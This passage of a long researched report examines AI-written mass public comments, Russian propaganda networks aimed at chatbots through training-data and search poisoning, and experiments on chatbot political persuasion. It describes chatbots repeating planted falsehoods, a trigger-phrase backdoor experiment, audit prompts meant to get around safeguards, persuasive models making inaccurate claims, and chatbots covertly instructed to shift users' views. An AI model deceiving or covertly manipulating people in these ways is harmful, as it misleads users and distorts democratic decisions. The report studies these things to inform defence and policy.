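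Weiss then asked 108 paid online workers to judge whether comments came from a person or a machine. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. A careful official might have done better against unselected text, because the workers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment and Weiss had already thrown out the worst half of the machine's output. But current models write far better than GPT-2 and don't need that selection.

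Some of the 1,001 comments repeated arguments like those that had led courts to block work requirements in other states. An agency can weigh such arguments regardless of who wrote them. Other comments described invented experiences, including one supposedly from a social worker with 35 years in Idaho. These comments were false evidence, regardless of their effect on the count.

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote others like them. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and compared how often the legislators replied. They reasoned that a busy office would not answer obviously automated messages.

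Overall, the reply rate for GPT-3's letters was only two percentage points lower than for human-written letters. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's letters did slightly better on education, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by about four points. One legislator grew suspicious of a letter in which "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father.

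Neither set of emails came from real constituents, so the experiment tested whether machine writing would reveal the pretence, and mostly it did not. A reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering, not that anyone changed a vote.

### Southern California's 20,000 emails

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have added fees, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater, and set sales targets for electric models. The district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though an item on its agenda usually draws a handful of comments.

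The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. The Los Angeles Times uncovered the details through public records, and Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints its report. CiviClick advertises that its AI helps write custom letters instead of identical ones, but it is unclear how this campaign used AI. The company did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests.

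Its chief executive had told a trade magazine that the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4 percent of them sent a message, and genuine supporters could account for that. Klink said the campaign made it easy for residents to voice their concerns, but did not say who had paid for it.

Custom wording can cause problems for the receiver even when every sender is genuine. Staff can read a form letter once and count the signatures. If software rewords each copy, they have to read them all to learn that they make the same point, and they may not realise that one organiser was behind them.

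The district's cybersecurity team asked a small sample of the people named whether they had sent or authorised an email. Only five replied, of whom two said yes and three knew nothing about it. This is good evidence that the campaign used some names without consent, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of names used without consent could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. People who are surprised to hear of an email in their name may also be more likely to reply. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

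The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. People inside the agency told the Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, and the headline states this as fact. But the board also faced other pressures. A federal court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban, and the US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if the board went ahead. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and by Klink's count almost 40 local governments were opposed. Two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. In a vote that close, a small influence could have been decisive, but the Times did not identify any member whose vote the emails changed.

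In February 2026, campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to CleanTechnica (2026). The article also reports that constituents in North Carolina denied sending CiviClick emails about gas projects there.

### Cases from 2026

A smaller campaign followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where another air district was preparing to phase out gas water heaters. At least 85 letters against the plan came from a software company that uses AI and had been paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter. The council did not say what the money was for. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who had not authorised the emails in their names, according to Entangled Text's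 *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026), a summary by a seller of AI writing tools.

Anyone can read 85 letters in an afternoon, so almost all the harm here came from deception. In the spring, district staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. On 4 November the board kept the rule but moved its start to January 2028 and exempted some households, including those on low incomes (Bay Area Air District, *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments*, 2026). By then the board could have known about the letters for at least a month, so they probably do not explain its final decision, though they may have affected the staff's earlier advice.

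In the European Union, the tobacco company Philip Morris International used a tool to write letters for people who did take part in a public consultation. The European Commission had asked for views on stricter tobacco rules and received about 88,000 responses in a month, when similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. Posters in tobacco shops carried a code that opened the tool on the customer's phone. The customer answered a few questions, and the tool wrote a first-person response ready to send.

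National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Dutch broadcasters NOS and Pointer. Only one of the eleven concerns that users could select favoured stricter rules. The investigators found at least 50 responses in which the tool had added objections to the rules that the customer had not selected. They ran more than 65,000 responses through Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* used, and it classed 22,500 (35 percent) as AI-written. Dutch News' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) puts the share at about 30 percent.

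According to Eunews (2026), the company had already defended the tool as a way to help citizens take part and accused its critics of trying to silence those citizens. The Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded the company, but for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, a rule that would not apply to the same campaign by another industry.

A British case shows how far fake responses can shift the apparent support for a policy. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a press report about a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 government consultation on vaping. Officials judged 76 percent of the 118,756 responses fraudulent. Of the valid responses, 79.6 percent supported the plans for disposable vapes. If every fraudulent response opposed the plans, support would have been about 19 percent without filtering. Most of the fakes ticked the same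 boxes on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't require generative AI and probably made them easier to find.

### Help, ghostwriting and borrowed names

An official could receive three identical letters objecting to the cost of a new water heater. One homeowner explained her worries to a chatbot, corrected its draft and sent it. Another ticked some boxes on a website and sent the letter it wrote without reading it. The third has never heard of the letter sent in her name.

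The homeowner who corrected her draft deceived nobody. Organised campaigns can be just as honest. For example, the environmental law group Earthjustice urged supporters of the Southern California rules to write to the board. If thousands of people write to the board in this way, the harm comes from volume.

A letter that a real person agrees to send without reading should be counted. But the reasons in it may be the organiser's, as with the Philip Morris tool, and an official could mistake one company's case for the experience of thousands of citizens. A letter sent without the named person's consent makes the count itself false and attributes to that person a statement they did not make.

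| Safeguard | Person used AI to write | Person agreed but did not read | Name used without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector | Flags an honest letter | Flags it if AI wrote it | Flags it only if AI wrote it |
| Puzzle to block bots | Lets it through | Lets it through if the person presses "send" | Slows automated sending |
| Code sent to the person's email or phone | Lets it through | Lets it through | Stops it, unless the sender controls the address |
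| Asking a sample of people about the full text | Confirms it | Can reveal arguments they do not hold | Reveals it |
| Naming who organised and paid | Little effect | Shows whose arguments they are | Works only if the organiser is honest |

AI detectors are a poor fit because they identify whether someone used AI to write a letter, while the official needs to know whether the named person agrees with it. A detector would have flagged the honest homeowner who used AI and missed the fake comments built from templates in 2017.

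Weiss recommended puzzles as a quick first step and confirmation codes as a stronger check. He conceded that a well-funded sender could set up any number of email addresses, although these would leave a trail for investigators. Codes would also rule out anonymous comments, unless agencies accepted such comments under a separate label. If the message with the code included the full letter, people who had agreed to join a campaign could see what it had written for them.

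Checking afterward whether people consented takes few replies. If a campaign used one name in ten without permission, the chance that 30 randomly chosen people include at least one who denies writing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only one person in ten replies, staff have to contact 300 people to get 30 replies, which is much less work than reading 20,000 emails. The Southern California district had too few replies to estimate a rate, and a larger sample before the vote could have given the board an estimate.

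Disclosure rules suit campaigns that write on behalf of people who have agreed to it. A 2019 California law requires automated accounts to identify themselves when they try to influence people on political matters, but it does not mention AI and may not cover an email sent under a resident's own name.

These checks don't reduce the amount of reading when the senders are genuine. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators learn what the public thinks from district polls and town meetings, and give less weight to the amount of mail. A board that did so could read letters for their arguments, group those that make the same point and answer each point once. A lobbyist would then gain very little by faking 20,000 senders. But a small agency may not have the money for polls, and a general poll can miss the few people whom a rule affects most.

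## Propaganda sites: DCWeekly and the Pravda network

People can ignore a propaganda site, whereas a regulator's staff have to open the letters they receive. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that getting a falsehood into people's social media feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does not lower that cost. If they are right, a tool that writes more articles should be of little use to an influence operation, which is an organised, concealed effort to change what a public believes or does.

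Their example was a hoax from that year, an AI-made image of an explosion at the Pentagon. The image was crude, with blurred fence bars, and the local fire department soon denied the story, but the hoax still caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. The account behind it had a blue check on Twitter, which made it look like a news organisation, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared the image. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The case supports the claim that distribution mattered more than production, but it also suggests that distribution is sometimes cheap, because anyone could buy a blue check by then.

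### More output before Armenia's election

Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026 is a better test. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan had moved the country towards the European Union, and Russian operations had campaigned against his government for more than a year. *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia's electoral information space* (2026), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on online propaganda, compares the months before the vote with a period in 2025. Pro-Russian sites published about 16 percent more in the months before the vote, but mainstream Armenian outlets cited Russian-origin content 23 times per 1,000 articles, down from 44.

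False claims did better on social media. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 18 false claims about Armenia's government in 13,883 posts and articles, which drew 45 million views. The items averaged about 3,200 views each and were spread over 11 platforms and eight languages, so the total is weak evidence of how many Armenian voters saw them. Marinier and Châtelet (2026), in *Noise Without Effect*, searched TikTok from Paris for Pashinyan's name and found mostly hostile videos. Most of the top accounts used AI, but this did not reliably bring them more views.

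Pashinyan won, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without the campaign, so his victory doesn't show that it failed. The evidence on reach fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, since making more items did not by itself bring a larger audience.

### DCWeekly's switch to AI

Extra output can help a deceiver in other ways. DCWeekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with a professional template and invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were ordinary news taken from elsewhere, but the operators placed more than a dozen invented stories among them, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one accusing President Volodymyr Zelensky of buying luxury yachts.

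The ordinary articles made the invented ones look like the work of a newsroom. A constant supply of news used to be a sign of a real newsroom, because it took a staff to produce. DCWeekly gave the same impression first by copying articles and later by using AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the switch to study what AI changed.

Researchers dated DCWeekly's switch to generative AI to 20 September 2023. Before then, they found, the site had copied every story almost word for word from a small group of other websites. After the switch the wording was new, but many stories still had the same facts, quotations and images as an article published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first also carried a leftover note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leftover notes showed that the operators had asked for cynicism about the US government and NATO,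 or for a slant towards Republicans. The operators had also used AI to score articles by importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

Wack and colleagues had collected the site's posts before its exposure. Between April and November 2023 the site published 22,889 articles, or about 94 a day. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the gain. The operators may also have changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

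To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that divides each article's text among 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the article that belongs to a topic. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the text spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues infer that the site covered more subjects, but the rise is better evidence that individual articles became more mixed, because a site that ran 28 single-topic articles on 28 different topics would average zero.

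The change in sources is stronger evidence of a wider range. Before it used AI, DCWeekly copied from a few highly partisan sites whose slant already suited it. With AI, it could take a Fox News report, or a translated Russian one, and add the slant itself. It wrote more about guns, crime and international affairs in October 2023 than in June, and the increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

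The researchers also tested whether the faster method produced less convincing propaganda. They chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, each of whom saw articles from only one period. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main point well above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups found the site about equally credible.

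AI let the site publish far more without a measurable loss of persuasiveness per article, at least in articles about Ukraine. The participants read the articles because the survey asked them to, and the study did not count the site's real visitors, so it doesn't contradict the claim that distribution is the hard part. The yacht story alone reached a large audience because people shared it.

Exposure also did less damage to the operators because they could replace a site very cheaply. In the months after the BBC's report, several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets from other American cities. Removing one sender achieved little, as it had when banned reporters returned to curl under new names.

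### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for truth, publishes on a much larger scale. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified it in February 2024 and named TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as its administrator. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The network translates and republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram, and writes no news of its own. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that it publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

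Few people visit the sites. NewsGuard cites traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one English-language site and 1,006 for another, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. If all 150 sites drew about a thousand visitors a month, the network would publish about two articles for every visitor.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience was probably machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing text for automated programs to collect so that large language models will repeat it. The evidence that Pravda has this aim is indirect, mainly its tiny readership and the effort it puts into appearing in search results.

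Leaked documents provide more direct evidence about another Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents include plans for sites resembling Wikipedia and for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The agency created at least three of the Wikipedia-style sites before a hosting company blocked them.

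### Two routes into a chatbot

A web page can affect a chatbot's answers if a developer includes it in the text used to train the model, or if the chatbot finds it in a web search while preparing an answer.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines how Pravda articles could enter AI training data. Many AI developers use text from Common Crawl, the archive that Visokay and colleagues sampled for AI-written pages. Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages contained all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it.

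Even a tiny share of a model's training data can matter. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt models of various sizes. But those documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is probably easier than changing their answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine.

DFRLab also tested what Llama 3.1, a large Meta model, had memorised by giving it an article's opening sentence and checking whether it produced the rest. It completed a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by a different Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The number of archived pages therefore seems a poor guide to what a model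 learns, perhaps because developers filter their data. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not measure Pravda's own effect.

A chatbot that searches the web can find Pravda's pages even if they were not in its training data. Links from other websites help those pages rank higher in search results. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reports that hundreds of web pages outside the network link to it. An earlier DFRLab investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources.

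### Why two audits gave different answers

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported an audit of ten chatbots in which about a third of the answers repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found a much lower rate.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
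|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each entered eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found similar rates of links to Pravda and differ mainly on how often the chatbot repeated the claim. Much of that gap probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. For each claim, NewsGuard asked one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one written as if by a user trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. It counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim, even with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

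The choice of chatbots may also have affected the results. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each chatbot, so readers cannot compare the two audits on the chatbots they both covered. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts.

NewsGuard's figure is a poor measure of Pravda's influence. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda page, and some of those rejected the claim. So at least 95 of the 151 had no Pravda link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so some of their answers may have drawn on Pravda without linking to it. But RT and other outlets had also published many of the claims, and a chatbot could have found them there.

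The lower figure is also limited, because its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts and nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Four answers used Pravda to support a false claim. About ten others presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still mislead a reader who does not know what Pravda is.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. A search on such a topic returns whatever has been published, even if the source is poor. In their audit, 14 of the 34 links came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts that the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. None came from prompts about the three claims that mainstream outlets had widely debunked. The researchers argue that if the flood of pages had changed chatbots' answers generally, links should have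 appeared across all kinds of questions.

Their evidence counts against a general effect, but a deliberate flood of articles can still have an effect where there is a data void. On a subject with thousands of reliable articles, a hundred Pravda pages may never reach the top of a search. Where nobody else has written anything, a single page can supply the whole answer. By republishing almost everything, Pravda can fill voids without predicting where they will be, although Alyukov and colleagues think a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics. If one Pravda article in 10,000 were the only page answering a question that someone later asked, 3.6 million articles would cover 360 such questions.

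The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives an example from this summer. Russian sites reported that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye in Ukraine. Mainstream outlets did not cover the capture, because it had not happened. The organisation, a nonprofit that tracks disinformation, asked Mistral Large about the capture eight times. Some answers stated it as fact, while at least one correctly found no evidence for it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim but attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

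Mistral and Claude each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim about 70 percent of the time. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 34 percent of all its answers. Claude did so in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all its answers. The researchers built the questions from known data voids, so these rates describe a chatbot's weakest subjects and cannot be applied to its answers in general.

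### How many pages a deceiver needs

In a 2026 audit by the British think tank Demos, ten articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice were enough to supply AI models with false answers. The foundation poses as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos took 50 claims from the articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in three languages.

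In 16.6 percent of answers, the models treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it. In another 31 percent, they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. They rejected the claims in 52 percent. OpenAI replied that the model tested had since been retired and had been available only to developers, and Mistral said that its ready-made assistant works differently from the raw model. The first two rates may therefore be higher than those for the products most people use.

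Carl Miller, who helped found the Demos research unit, blamed technical details that made the foundation look genuine to AI systems. This deception about the source requires far fewer pages than Pravda publishes.

Established propaganda outlets can also get into chatbots' answers without flooding the web with articles. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) analysed 300 answers from four chatbots to questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. About 18 percent of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, with a rate of 11 percent for neutral questions and 24 percent for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the sample came from the Pravda network. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (The Insider, September 2026) reported that Reporters Without Borders had found most chatbots still giving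 users content from outlets the European Union has sanctioned.

Models also differ in how susceptible they are to Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports a test of 60 models by the Institute of the Estonian Language, in which Anthropic's Claude models scored best and Mistral's newest was in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers and could have favoured its own family, but disinformation experts checked its grading.

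Blocking known propaganda sites may do less than expected to stop chatbots from agreeing with false claims. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a real effect. Another possible explanation is that the same claims were available on sites outside the list, which NewsGuard had warned would happen if developers blocked only Pravda.

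### What depended on volume and what on belief

DCWeekly published in volume to disguise itself, much as Michael Smith used hundreds of thousands of songs to hide his fake listeners. The harm came from people believing the invented stories. If the site had honestly disclosed who ran it, its 94 articles a day would have done little damage, because readers could have gone elsewhere.

Pravda's millions of pages make it more likely that one of them will be all a chatbot can find on some subject. Someone who asks the chatbot about that subject never sees the other pages, so the volume doesn't take up their attention. They are harmed by believing a false answer, and one page can be enough to produce it. The volume instead burdens search engines and AI developers, who have to filter the pages out.

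Another Russian campaign, Operation Overload, has aimed volume directly at people by flooding fact-checkers and researchers with requests to debunk false stories. Each request takes time to check even if nobody believes the story, so a newsroom that answers them all has less time for falsehoods that are spreading.

It is not known how often people ask chatbots the obscure questions that Pravda's articles might answer. The audits measure only how chatbots answer questions that researchers chose. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. If those data showed that such questions were rare, Pravda's 3.6 million articles a year would have almost as few readers through chatbots as they have on its own sites.

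## Persuasion by chatbot and the record of recent elections

A chatbot that repeats a story from the Pravda network usually does so because its search found no better source. Someone who controls a chatbot can also instruct it to change people's minds, and researchers have run large experiments to test how well this works. A single conversation moved opinions far more than campaign advertising usually does, but nobody has found an effect of that size in a real election.

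### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of 707 statements of opinion on British politics, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

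The effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 59, the effect is nine points. This does not mean nine people in a hundred changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees. A person changes sides only by crossing the middle, as in a move from 46 to 55.

The average conversation had an effect of 9.4 points. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what increased it.

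| What the researchers changed | Gain in points | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message by it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| A later release of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 | 8.3 |
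| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The small gain from personal information counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring each message to its target. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values also worked less well than instructions to use facts. Across the eight styles of argument the researchers tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

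A propagandist would not need one of the leading companies' models. When a second model chose its replies, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o had in August 2024.

One month later, the researchers contacted people who had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, or between three and four points if the original effect was about nine. A conversation of about nine minutes had therefore produced a lasting change, though the participants had no further contact with the chatbot and the month was not during an election campaign.

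### Persuading people with true and false claims

A clearly labelled chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate claims persuades without deceiving, much as a canvasser or a newspaper editorial does. The accuracy of a chatbot's claims therefore matters as much as the size of its effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, after comparing its scores on a sample with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, meaning a score above 50 out of 100. But the share was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. When the later release of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

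The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. The effect rose to 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. Conversations in this set-up contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conversations. The most persuasive chatbot would therefore make almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

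If a chatbot made a new claim every 24 seconds in a nine-minute conversation, few people could check them all. Volume and deception reinforce each other within a single exchange, because the number of claims both persuades the reader and exceeds what the reader can verify.

The false claims may not add to the persuasion. A model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model with ordinary instructions to supply facts, though this was a weak test because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News that lies are not "more compelling than truth". He suspects that a model pushed for ever more facts runs out of real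 ones and starts to invent them.

This finding suggests that a campaign with no wish to lie could still misinform people by instructing a chatbot to be as convincing as possible. Accurate claims can also mislead by omission, which counting inaccurate claims would not detect.

### Voters in three countries

Rand also worked on experiments, published in *Nature*, that used real candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, asked each how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and use facts. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

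*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results on a scale of 0 to 100. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

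The American effect, averaged over supporters and opponents, was only two to three points, and about a third of it remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study. The commentary also describes a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which the effect exceeded ten points. Most Americans had probably formed a firm view of Trump by 2024, while few had thought much about psychedelics. Persuasion seems to be easiest on subjects people know little about, and voters know more about presidential candidates than about most subjects.

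In these experiments too, the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts. They were also more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries claims made for right-leaning candidates were less accurate. Panels with equal numbers of people from the left and right reached the same conclusion. A likely explanation is that the models learned from online text, where people on the right share more inaccurate claims, as earlier research on social media had found.

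The participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, so the large effects did not depend on concealing this. Another study, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), found that telling people about the intent to persuade weakens the effect, which bears on how well labels can work.

### Chatbots against debating champions

The experiments matter more if chatbots are more persuasive than the people campaigns can already hire. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid several kinds of people to compete with recent models in text conversations about British policy.

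| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Before the second round, they studied the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

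The AI's advantage came from the amount of text it produced. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This result fits the earlier finding that persuasion rises with the number of claims, and suggests that the models are no better than a champion debater at choosing what to write.

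Changing what someone does is harder than changing their answer in a survey, but the AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points. The size of the change in people's attitudes did not predict the size of the change in their behaviour, so the many experiments that measure only attitudes may not predict votes well.

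### Eight weeks in ordinary use

All these people had agreed to a conversation, and most were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey. Voters who do not open campaign leaflets may also be unwilling to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a campaign's chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested chatbot persuasion in the field. They built a chatbot service that worked like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. On 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

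For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey at the end. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it can come up in talk about jobs, money or AI.

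| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The last row gives the change in the share of people who would vote the way the chatbot argued if the survey question were a ballot measure. For the hidden persuasion, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

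The chatbot had few opportunities for hidden persuasion. After five weeks and many thousands of conversations, only a third of the people in that group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, and exposure rose to 60 percent.

Low exposure explains at most part of the gap. If the hidden instructions affected only the 60 percent who saw a mention, the effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The chatbot could make at most one passing remark per conversation, and such a remark contains few claims. The weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect over time.

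The same service could persuade people when they talked about the chosen subject. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to favour social media or to give a balanced view. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

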